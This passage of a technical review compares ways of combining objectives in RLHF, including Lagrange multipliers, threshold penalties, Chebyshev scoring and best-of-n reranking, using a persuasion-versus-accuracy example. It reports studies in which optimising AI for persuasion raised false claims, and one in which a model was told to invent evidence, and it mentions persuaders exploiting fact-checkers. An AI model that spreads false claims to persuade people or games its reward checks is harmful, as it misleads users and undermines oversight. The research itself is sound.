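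When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 was also instructed to expect more helpful information from answers that were already harmless. A short refusal could therefore be judged less harmless than a longer safe answer. This would particularly lower the results for high fixed weights, which encourage refusals.

The experiment is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier can find a useful balance without a search over weights, but weak evidence that no fixed weight could do as well. A better test would fix the weight at the multiplier's final value, use the same loss and KL penalty, and compare average reward and cost as well as win rates. If the two models performed equally well, the multiplier's benefit would be that it finds the weight.

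A multiplier can still be worth using. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints in deep learning, points out that a multiplier can reach the target in one training run, while tuning a fixed penalty takes repeated runs. In one of its experiments, the multiplier met the required limit with 84% accuracy, while the closest fixed penalty met it with 74%. Trying more penalties might have narrowed the gap, but it would have taken more runs.

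*Position* also gives a non-convex problem in which no fixed penalty leads to the right solution but a strongly damped multiplier does. Damping acts like an extra penalty on the squared distance from the accuracy floor. For example, at k = 17.14, subtracting (κ/2) × (0.80 − accuracy)² from each reply's reward makes reply C, with 8 points of persuasion and 80% accuracy, the best single reply once κ exceeds about 51.

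C loses this advantage if only average accuracy counts, because the mixture of A and B then beats it. Safe RLHF limits average cost and samples its answers during training, so a non-convex frontier is unlikely to explain its result.

### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed coefficient but apply it only to violations of the limit:

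average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit).

For an accuracy floor of 80%, the objective is average persuasion − λ × max(0, 0.80 − average accuracy). With any λ above 17.14, the best policy is a mixture of 3/7 A and 4/7 B, which averages 8.57 persuasion points and exactly 80% accuracy. A weighted sum with k = 20 would select B instead, because it continues to reward accuracy above the floor. At λ = 15, the penalty is too weak to enforce the floor, and A is the best policy. The developer therefore needs a λ above the threshold but doesn't have to tune it exactly.

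Pandit and colleagues' theorem requires a much larger coefficient. It guarantees that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With a maximum reward of 12 points of persuasion and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the minimum λ is 12/0.01 = 1,200. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be negative, doubling the coefficient restores the guarantee.

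The theorem applies to the average over answers, as in Safe RLHF, and training may not find the optimal policy. Pandit and colleagues chose an average because they expected a limit on every answer to make training brittle. Their penalty can also cause oscillation because it switches off when the measured average meets the limit and on again when the average exceeds the limit.

One test compared a coefficient that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. The prompts included jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Many answers to the jailbreaks remained harmful with the varying coefficient. The fixed coefficient kept all answers within the limit but made them much less helpful. Because the coefficients differed both in size and in whether they varied, the test cannot separate the two effects.

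The loss of helpfulness is also surprising, because raising a coefficient that is already high enough should not change the optimal policy. Noise is one possible cause, because if the true average is exactly at the limit, about half of training batches will exceed it by chance and trigger the penalty.

#### Comparing the penalty with the multiplier

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one that learns only from labels marking answers as safe or harmful, not from comparisons between answers. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination of cost model and training objective. For each randomly selected prompt, people then judged one answer from each model.

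| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty produced more safe answers than the multiplier with both cost models, by 6.3 percentage points with the old one and 18.3 with the new one. Changing the cost model had a larger effect than changing the objective. The new cost model increased the share of safe answers by 11.3 points with the multiplier and 23.3 with the fixed penalty. This comparison between the fixed penalty and the multiplier is more direct than the one with seven fixed weights.

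The multiplier may have been at a disadvantage with the new cost model, whose scores run only from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, a score can exceed the limit by at most 0.5, while Safe RLHF's costs can exceed the limit by several points. Pandit and colleagues kept the main training setup from Safe RLHF. If that included the first-round step size of α = 0.01, the multiplier would take about 100 updates to double from 1 to 2 even if every answer had the maximum cost. With an average excess of 5 points, it would double in about 10 updates. A larger step size might therefore have closed part of the gap.

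The accuracy of the old cost model is also in dispute. On 1,000 test answers, Pandit and colleagues found that the model caught all 534 harmful ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their cost models. A different model version, test set or cut-off might explain the difference.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to training on comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so a safe answer that repeatedly loses to even safer ones can end up with a cost above zero. They also found that the old model reacted to words such as "dangerous", flagging a reply that told the user not to attempt social engineering because it is dangerous and unethical.

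### Requiring high confidence that a limit holds

A model can meet a limit on the training sample by luck and exceed it on other prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. They train under a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. They then test the trained model on prompts held back from training. The model passes only if

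average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ limit,

where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence level. If the model fails, the method returns no model.

For an accuracy floor, the same test would compare the floor with measured accuracy minus the margin of error. For the mixture of A and B, the margin on 400 conversations at 90% confidence is 1.1 percentage points, so the model would need a measured accuracy of at least 81.1% to meet an 80% floor. Raising average accuracy to that level would lower persuasion by about 0.19 points.

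Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials of their method with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and an allowed failure rate of 10%. The method never returned a model that exceeded the harmfulness limit. This fits the guarantee, although 30 successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Every model passed the held-out test, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

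They also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits on average cost, training one model per method and limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only theirs met −9 and −12. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, and rated the rest as ties. A stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so a gain on both goals again suggests that training stopped short of an optimum or that GPT-4's judgements differ from the trained scores.

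The guarantee covers only the average cost measured by the cost model, and it assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The limit's meaning is also less clear than that of an 80% accuracy floor, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons. Adding the same number to every cost leaves all comparisons unchanged, so a cost of zero does not necessarily mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

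### How accuracy differs from harmlessness

The separate labels in Safe RLHF carry over easily to persuasion, since persuasion and accuracy are already measured separately. Its repeated rounds are also useful, because once a persuader has learned to exploit a reward model or fact-checker, it needs to be replaced with one trained on the persuader's recent messages. But measuring persuasion on people again in every round would be expensive.

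The results on the trade-off itself carry over less well to persuasion and accuracy, because a harmless assistant can refuse. Asked for the ideal murder weapon, Dai and colleagues' first-round model declined but then described knives and guns. The final model refused, suggested contacting the police and mentioned crisis centres. Refusing such a request makes the assistant little less useful, since developers do not want it to comply and it can still answer ordinary questions in full. The two goals therefore often apply to different prompts, which makes it easier to improve both at once.

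A persuader has no comparable fallback. Suppose it can also refuse, which earns 0 persuasion points and counts as 100% accurate. Sending A half the time and refusing the other half meets the 80% floor but averages only 6 points, compared with 8.57 for the mixture of A and B. False claims and persuasive arguments also occur in the same reply, so the model has to learn which claims to leave out while keeping the argument convincing.

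Harm labels are also usually binary, while accuracy is the share of claims that are correct. A rule that every reply must be at least 80% accurate turns accuracy into a binary label, but it treats replies with 79% and 10% accuracy alike.

A floor on average accuracy restricts bad replies more than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost does. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if it averages 80%, at most half of the replies can be 60% accurate or less. Safe RLHF's costs have no fixed lower bound, so very safe answers can offset any share of harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

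Safe RLHF lists controversial topics and politics as a harm category, and GPT-4's instructions favoured answers that avoided political controversy or handled it neutrally. A model that argues for a policy can do neither, so its developer would need a different checker.

A fact-checker may also make more errors on contested political claims, where the verdict can depend on a definition or the choice of time period. Suppose 90% of the claims on each side of a debate are true, but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims on the first side and 20% on the second. If it also rejects every false claim, measured accuracy is 85.5% for the first side and 72% for the second. An 80% floor for each side would not affect the first but would raise the multiplier for the second, pushing the model to drop true arguments. A high-confidence test with the same checker would not reveal the error.

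## Non-linear ways of combining the two scores

An accuracy floor on every reply treats 79% and 10% accuracy alike. Other non-linear rules are more gradual.

The table shows four such rules applied to reply A (12 points of persuasion, 60% accuracy), reply B (6 points, 95%) and reply C (8 points, 80%).

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall after rescaling (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | C |
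| Persuasion − 40 × shortfall below 80% accuracy | 4 | 6 | 8 | C |
| Persuasion × accuracy | 7.20 | 5.70 | 6.40 | A |
| Persuasion × accuracy^1.5 | 5.58 | 5.56 | 5.72 | C |

Three of the four select C, which no weighted sum can do. They do so only if the developer scores each reply before averaging.

### Chebyshev scoring

The first rule is Chebyshev scoring, also spelled Tchebycheff. It rates a reply by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value of each score:

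max{w × (best persuasion − persuasion), (1 − w) × (best accuracy − accuracy)}.

The reply with the smallest result wins. Both scores need a common scale. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, C falls short by 0.667 on persuasion and 0.429 on accuracy. A and B each have the best value on one score and the worst on the other, so their largest shortfall is 1. The table leaves out the equal weights, which would halve every entry. C wins for every w between 0.3 and 0.6, A wins above that range, and B wins below it.

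For any reply on the frontier, some value of w selects it, whatever the frontier's shape. C is selected when the weights are inversely proportional to its shortfalls, which means w = 0.391 and both weighted shortfalls equal 0.261. Another reply could get a lower result only with smaller shortfalls on both scores, and no reply beats C on both.

This argument involves dividing by the shortfalls, so they must be above zero. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, therefore measure shortfalls from a point slightly better than the best value of each score.

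Chebyshev scoring also depends only on the largest shortfall, so at equal weights a reply with 8 points and 72% accuracy ties with C. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum breaks such ties in favour of the better reply.

The result also depends on the range used for rescaling. Murillo-González and colleagues use the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. If the model had once produced a reply with 20 points and 30% accuracy, C's largest shortfall would rise to 0.857 and A's would fall to 0.571, making A the best reply. Fixing the range before training prevents such changes.

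If the developer averages the scores before applying Chebyshev scoring, an equal mixture of A and B beats C. The mixture averages 0.5 on both rescaled scores, so its largest shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.667 for C. In general, the best policy sends A with probability w and B otherwise. At w = 3/7, this mixture has 8.57 points and 80% accuracy. Raising w from 0.50 to 0.51 changes A's share by one percentage point, whereas the same change in a weighted sum without a KL penalty switches the policy to A alone. Chebyshev scoring of averages therefore lets the developer control the mixture, although it cannot select C.

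The smooth version replaces the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, a and b, with

μ × ln(e^(a/μ) + e^(b/μ)).

When μ is close to 0, this is almost the same as taking the larger shortfall. When μ is large, it ranks replies almost as a weighted sum would. With both weights set to 1, C is the best reply when μ is below about 2.5, and A and B tie for best above that.

### Penalising low accuracy in each reply

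The second rule in the table subtracts k times the amount by which a reply falls short of 80% accuracy. This is often called a hinge penalty because its graph bends at 80%. A scores 12 − 0.2k, while B and C keep their 6 and 8 points, so C is the best reply for every k above 20. The penalty of Pandit and colleagues has the same form but applies to average accuracy, so it leads to the mixture of A and B instead.

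If the threshold is above C's accuracy, k must be chosen more carefully. With a threshold of 85%, the penalty also applies to C, which is best only when k is between 20 and 40. With a threshold of 90% or more, no value of k makes C the best. With a threshold of 70%, A's shortfall is smaller, so C is best only when k exceeds 40.

A steep hinge also gives a clear training signal. With equal starting probabilities and a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy at k = 40 sends C 87% of the time. The last rule in the table also ranks C first, but only by 0.15 points, so with the same KL penalty its optimal policy sends C 37% of the time.

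### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying persuasion by accuracy selects A, even though a product seems like a natural way to require both. This happens because A is twice as persuasive as B, while B is only 1.58 times as accurate as A. Raising accuracy to a power p above 1 increases its influence. A wins when p is below 1.41, C wins when p is between 1.41 and 1.67, and B wins when p is above 1.67.

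Maximising persuasion × accuracy^p is the same as maximising

ln(persuasion) + p × ln(accuracy).

This is a weighted sum of logarithms, so it can select C only if C lies above the straight line between A and B when both scores are plotted as logarithms. At 8 points of persuasion, that line is at 78.5% accuracy, so C, with 80%, is just above it. If C had 78% accuracy, no choice of power would select it, although Chebyshev scoring still could. A product can therefore select points in shallow dents in the frontier but not in deep ones.

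A practical advantage of multiplying the two scores is that scaling every persuasion score by the same factor does not change how replies rank. The same reply therefore ranks first for receptive listeners and for resistant ones who move a third as far. With a fixed weighted sum, a less accurate reply can rank first for the receptive listeners.

But multiplying the scores also requires a meaningful zero, and persuasion can be negative when a reply puts listeners off. If two replies both score −2 points on persuasion, one with 60% accuracy gets −1.2 and one with 95% gets −1.9, so the less accurate reply ranks higher. A developer could set negative persuasion scores to zero, but then all replies that backfire would get the same score.

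### Noisy scores can change the ranking

Random errors that cancel out don't change the average of a weighted sum, but they can change the average of a non-linear score. Suppose the fact-checker's result for each reply is 5 percentage points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half. At k = 22, C then gets a hinge penalty of 1.1 half the time and none otherwise, so it averages 7.45. A is always below the threshold, so its errors cancel and it averages 7.6. A therefore wins on average, although C would win by 8 to 7.6 without the errors.

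Persuasion is much noisier, because individual ratings vary for many reasons. The hinge and product rules are linear in persuasion, so this noise averages out, but Chebyshev scoring is more sensitive to it. If each listener's measured change is 6 points above or below the true score with equal probability, C's largest shortfall averages 1.05, while A and B still average 1, so C loses its lead even though its true scores have not changed. A developer who uses Chebyshev scoring on each reply should therefore apply it to a reward model's prediction of average persuasion, not to one person's change in opinion.

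### Why the weights move during training

Training is straightforward when a rule applies to each reply, because the rule's output is that reply's reward. If the rule applies to averages instead, no reply has a fixed reward, because the value of sending A to one more listener depends on what everyone else receives.

Training can still proceed in small steps. Let F(P, Acc) be the rule, P the policy's average persuasion and Acc its average accuracy. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises F fastest, is

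∇F = (∂F/∂P) × ∇P + (∂F/∂Acc) × ∇Acc.

This is the gradient of a weighted sum, with

k = (∂F/∂Acc) / (∂F/∂P).

The difference from an ordinary weighted sum is that k changes as the averages change. For P × Acc^1.5, k equals 1.5 × P/Acc. The earlier threshold of 17.14 still determines whether A or B is the better reply at that moment:

| Current policy | Persuasion | Accuracy | k | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
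| A only | 12 | 60% | 30.0 | B |
| A, B and C equally often | 8.67 | 78.3% | 16.6 | A |
| 48.6% A, 51.4% B | 8.91 | 78.0% | 17.14 | A and B tie |
| B only | 6 | 95% | 9.5 | A |

The weight rises when accuracy is low and falls when it is high, like a Lagrange multiplier. Gradual training settles at the mixture in the third row, but training that switches to the best reply at every step alternates between A and B forever.

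Under ordinary Chebyshev scoring, a small change in the policy can switch the updates entirely from one objective to the other. At equal weights, a policy with 49% A and 51% B receives updates only for persuasion, and one with 51% A and 49% B receives updates only for accuracy. The smooth version makes this switch more gradual when μ is larger. When A's share is 55%, accuracy gets 52% of the weight in the update at μ = 1, 73% at μ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at μ = 0.01. Murillo-González and colleagues warn that such one-sided weights can make a network lose features it needs for the neglected objective.

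### Chebyshev scoring in two small environments

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested whether Chebyshev scoring finds trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. They used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each available action, but kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined the estimates when choosing an action.

In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine to either nearby treasures of low value or distant ones of high value. The frontier has ten known solutions and bends inwards. Shah and Jeewa trained a separate agent for each of 11 weightings. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good trade-offs for each action instead of combining the objectives.

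| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 of 10 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev scoring | 3 of 10 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 of 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the frontier, as the theory predicts. Chebyshev scoring typically found just one more solution, although the earlier argument shows that suitable weights exist for all ten. This is partly because eleven evenly spaced weightings don't necessarily include a suitable one for each solution. The argument also applies to complete outcomes, but the agent applies the rule at every step to estimates that leave out the rewards it has already collected. Shah and Jeewa also saw agents find solutions early in training and lose them later under both scoring rules.

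The extra solution is useful only if choosing randomly between the weighted sum's two solutions is unacceptable. It averages 1.96 units of treasure with a time penalty of 4.095. The weighted sum's first solution yields 1 unit with a penalty of 1, and its second yields 18.61 units with a penalty of 8.64. Choosing the second about 41% of the time and the first otherwise would give the same average penalty as the extra solution, but an average of 8.1 units of treasure.

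Hypervolume, a common measure, depends little on the middle of a frontier, so a method can have a high hypervolume without finding any non-convex part. It is the area (or volume, with more objectives) of all outcomes that at least one solution matches or beats, starting from a fixed reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume with two solutions out of ten. In the persuasion example, measured from zero on both scores, A and B cover an area of 9.3, and adding C raises it only to 9.7.

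The weighted sum did better in the second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of objects. Its hypervolume was 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scoring. It also found more solutions, 12 to 9 according to the results table and 14 to 11 according to the text. The true frontier is unknown, so its shape cannot be used to explain the result. Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run in Four-Room, and it would need far larger tables to cover a language model's possible conversations.

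### Failures in policy-gradient training

Language models usually learn by policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of replies directly. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried four non-linear objectives with PPO, a policy-gradient method, on simulated control tasks and report that all four failed. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range, here 0.8 to 1.2. They argue that this limit suits fixed weights, but that weights that vary with each batch make some updates too large and others too small.

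One of the four objectives was meant to be a smooth version of "improve the lowest score". Training was unstable when the non-linearity was strong, and the objective behaved like a weighted sum when it was weak. But the printed formula gives the most weight to the highest score instead. It always ranks A and B above C when applied to the rescaled replies. If the experiments used this formula, their failure is weak evidence against Chebyshev scoring.

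A second approach added the gap between a target score and the predicted score to the training signal. This gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it cannot favour a better action over a worse one. In an ordinary policy gradient, its effect averages out to zero, so it adds only noise.

The third approach was a product rule, with each objective's weight inversely proportional to its margin above a minimum. When the margin is small, a small error in estimating a score changes its weight a lot. If average accuracy is 65% and the minimum is 60%, estimating accuracy at 62.5% doubles the weight on accuracy. Limiting the weights made training more stable but removed the properties that had motivated the rule. The fourth approach switched between linear and non-linear combinations, and the weights changed abruptly at each switch.

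Ambadkar and colleagues give no scores or training curves for these attempts, so the size of the failures is unclear. The explanation also doesn't rule out every method that changes the weights during training, since a Lagrange multiplier changes too. A developer could avoid changes from batch to batch by measuring average scores on a large sample and keeping the weights fixed for a whole round of updates.

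Murillo-González and colleagues also used PPO to train a robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring the area. Across eight weightings, average hypervolume was 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for ordinary Chebyshev scoring. Smooth versions of Chebyshev scoring with a fixed μ ranged from 0.125 at μ = 0.01 to 0.200 at μ = 10, with worse results the more closely the rule resembled ordinary Chebyshev scoring.

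The paper's own method reached a hypervolume of 0.291. It gradually lowers μ during training but raises it again when the updates for different objectives often conflict. It also uses gradient projection, which removes the part of one objective's update that works against another's. Without the projection, hypervolume fell to 0.187, slightly below the weighted sum. With the other components in place, fixed values of μ gave between 0.262 and 0.290, and lowering μ on a schedule without reacting to conflicts gave 0.295.

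Most of the gain therefore came from the other changes to training, especially the projection, and little from adapting μ. With those changes, μ = 0.01 reached 0.276, which suggests that near-Chebyshev scoring can work with PPO. It is unclear whether the robot found a non-convex part of the frontier, because the frontier's shape is unknown and cannot be inferred from hypervolume.

### Moving weights in language models

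In 2025, Lu and colleagues tested two forms of dynamic reward weighting on language models. The first multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model extends the frontier found so far. Every objective gets the same factor, so the ratio between their weights never changes.

This should make almost no difference with GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a common factor. The exception is the factor's effect on any KL penalty included in the reward. Yet with weights that favoured accuracy, GRPO's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, and its average answer length fell from 701 to 619 tokens (short pieces of text). Differences of this size may therefore be largely chance variation between runs.

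The second form does change the ratio. It raises an objective's weight when a step that improves that objective would also improve the others, or when its own gradient is large. The table compares this form with the fixed weighting that had the highest accuracy under each training algorithm. RLOO, like REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method. The table's values are averages over the best trade-offs found during each run.

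| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Moving | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Moving | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 83.0% | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Moving | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

The moving weights usually gave shorter and clearer answers at similar accuracy. But a fixed-weight GRPO run from the first set of experiments had 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the moving weights in the second row. That run used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, while the second set used a decreasing learning rate and effectively switched clipping off, so the training settings may matter as much as the weights.

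The second method also has a linear goal. Lu and colleagues derive the weights that would most improve the unweighted sum of all objectives at the next step. With the rescaled replies, that sum is 1 for A and B and 0.905 for C, so the method does not favor C. Changing the weights during training may make it faster or steadier, but the theory behind the method does not show how it could reach a dent.

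#### A direct test of smooth Chebyshev scoring

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways of combining objectives in language-model training, including smooth Chebyshev scoring, a Lagrange multiplier and the moving weights of the 2025 study. Lu and Jiang call it the first systematic comparison of this kind. The main experiments again rewarded accurate, short and clear answers to mathematics problems.

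They also derive a rule for when one objective improves under any combined score. For a small training step of size η,

change in average accuracy ≈ η × covariance of accuracy and the combined score.

The covariance is positive if replies with high combined scores also tend to be accurate. If A, B and C are equally likely and the combined score is persuasion × accuracy, the covariance is −0.088. A step of η = 0.01 then lowers average accuracy by about 0.09 percentage points, even though accuracy is a factor in the score. A developer could check this covariance on sampled replies before training to see whether a rule is about to reduce accuracy, but it predicts only the effect of the next small step. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy fell from 50% to 36% after its peak, even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance when averaged over training.

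On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, smooth Chebyshev scoring ended with 44% accuracy, compared with an average of about 36% over three runs for a weighted sum. Accuracy with Chebyshev scoring had still fallen by at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, reached 42%, but the answers with Chebyshev scoring were three to four times as long, so the higher accuracy came with a loss on another objective. The Lagrange multiplier had almost the same result, so the benefit was not specific to Chebyshev scoring.

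COVER keeps a weighted sum and raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In the strongest version, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight and final accuracy was 43.5%, averaged over three runs.

Smooth Chebyshev scoring did better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model, where it improved all three objectives while accuracy under the weighted sum fell 20 percentage points from its peak. But most of the other methods also improved all three, and COVER had the highest final accuracy, at 65%. The weighted sum's drop in accuracy went away when the same model was trained with GRPO instead of REINFORCE, so its failure on this model was probably a training problem and not a dent in the frontier.

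## Choosing among sampled replies with reward models

Several of the non-linear rules failed because training with them was unstable. Best-of-n reranking avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged and applying the scoring rule each time the model has to reply:

1. The model samples n candidate replies to the conversation so far.
2. A reward model, a fact-checker or both score each candidate.
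3. The system sends the candidate that ranks highest and discards the rest.

After the listener answers, the system repeats these steps with the longer conversation.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write reply A (12 points of persuasion, 60% accuracy), reply B (6 points, 95%) or reply C (8 points, 80%). If the system samples n candidates and ranks them by persuasion alone, it sends A whenever at least one candidate is A, which has probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. With four candidates, it sends A 80% of the time. Compared with sending a single sampled reply, average persuasion rises from 8.7 to 11.2 points, and average accuracy falls from 78% to 64%. With 12 candidates, it sends A 99% of the time.

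### Reranking in political conversations

Before comparing AI with elite debaters, the same team tested reranking on people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging seven turns. The team measured persuasion on the same scale as in the study with debaters.

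The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. The team cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict from that partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs up, and ratings of qualities such as enjoyment and argument strength.

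At each turn in the later experiments, this reward model ranked the candidate replies (12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third) only by predicted persuasion. Accuracy was not a training target either, so the results show how optimizing only for persuasion affects accuracy.

The second experiment also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The 9,270 examples were conversations in which participants' opinions had moved further than their initial views and backgrounds would predict. In the combined condition, the fine-tuned model wrote the candidates and the reward model chose among them. The table shows persuasion in points above the control group.

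| Model | Neither method | Reranking | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 9.9 |

The paper's headline 51% gain from post-training matches the smaller model's rise from 5.9 to 9.0 points. With reranking, this model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A fact-checking model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. These are the average effects of each method on the two Llama models:

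| Method | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | +2.32 | −2.22 | +1.15 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 | +0.42 |

Hackenburg and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the combination. If the two effects add up, the combination was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the models with neither method. It was also 3.1 points more persuasive for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one. So the original models were probably not on the frontier, and a developer could improve both scores at once.

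Fine-tuning may have raised accuracy because the examples excluded conversations with the less persuasive models, which were mostly small. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate.

The accuracy figures exclude conversations without checkable claims, about a quarter of the total. Reranking increases the number of claims, so it may also change which conversations are included in the average. This could explain part of the 2.22-point drop.

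Reranking had less effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It had no measurable effect on their persuasiveness in the second experiment and raised it by 0.80 points in the third. Their accuracy did not change significantly in either experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more similar candidates, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. If predicted scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 candidates is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. Halving the standard deviation therefore halves the predicted gain, while going from 12 to 20 candidates increases it by only 15%.

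All candidates for a given turn also followed the same prompt, such as one asking for stories or one asking for facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that choosing among candidates from different prompts could make the replies more persuasive. But it could also reduce accuracy further, because the most persuasive prompt made some models much less accurate.

### Evidence that false claims are a by-product

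The most persuasive prompt was a request for facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, the number of accurate claims still roughly doubled, from fewer than 8 to more than 15.

The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, gives a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* Models that make more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The false claims would then be a by-product of making so many claims, and the persuasion would come from the others.

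Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and did not significantly change persuasion (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 0.3). The test is weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little. A model that invented most of its evidence might have had a different effect.

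They also compared all the experimental conditions, using the average number of claims and the average number of false claims to predict persuasion. In the third experiment, each additional true claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional false claim with 0.30 points less than a true one. False claims did not add significantly to persuasion in any of the experiments once the total number of claims was held constant. These results are only correlations, since conditions with more false claims may have had less capable models or differed in other ways.

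The number of claims explains only part of why reranking made replies more persuasive. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so the 1.15 claims that reranking added would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. The reward model must have favoured other qualities too, and the study does not show whether those qualities conflict with accuracy.

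If false claims are mostly a by-product, selecting replies for accuracy should reduce persuasion only slightly. The fine-tuning result supports this, because the number of claims and their accuracy rose together. Adding accuracy to the ranking would test it directly.

### Three ways to include accuracy

A developer can rank candidates by a weighted score, persuasion + k × accuracy. Alternatively, the system can discard candidates below an accuracy threshold and send the most persuasive of the rest, or discard those below a persuasion threshold and send the most accurate.

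The table shows which reply each rule sends, depending on which replies are among the candidates.

| Rule | A, B and C | B and C | A and C | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, k = 10 | A | C | A | A |
| Weighted score, k = 25 | B | B | C | B |
| At least 80% accuracy, then most persuasive | C | C | C | B |
| At least 8 points, then most accurate | C | C | C | A |

As with weighted-sum training, no value of k makes C the best reply when A and B are both among the candidates. C can be chosen if A is missing and k is below 13.3, or if B is missing and k is above 20. Between these values, C loses to both A and B, so it is chosen only if every candidate is C.

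Such gaps in the sample may be common. If the model writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, a sample of 12 has a 54% chance of containing no A. With k = 10, the system therefore sends C about 54% of the time. With 100 candidates, this falls to 0.6%. The weighted score still favors A, so the system sends C only because small samples often lack A.

The 80% filter selects C whenever C is among the candidates. It enforces the accuracy floor on every reply, which training with a KL penalty cannot guarantee.

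The reverse order sets no minimum for accuracy. When C is missing, it sends A, while the accuracy filter sends B. The reverse order is also less reliable if it keeps a fixed number of candidates instead of using a persuasion threshold. With 12 candidates and A, B and C equally likely, keeping the six most persuasive and choosing the most accurate of them selects C in 76% of cases. In another 18%, all six are A, so it sends A.

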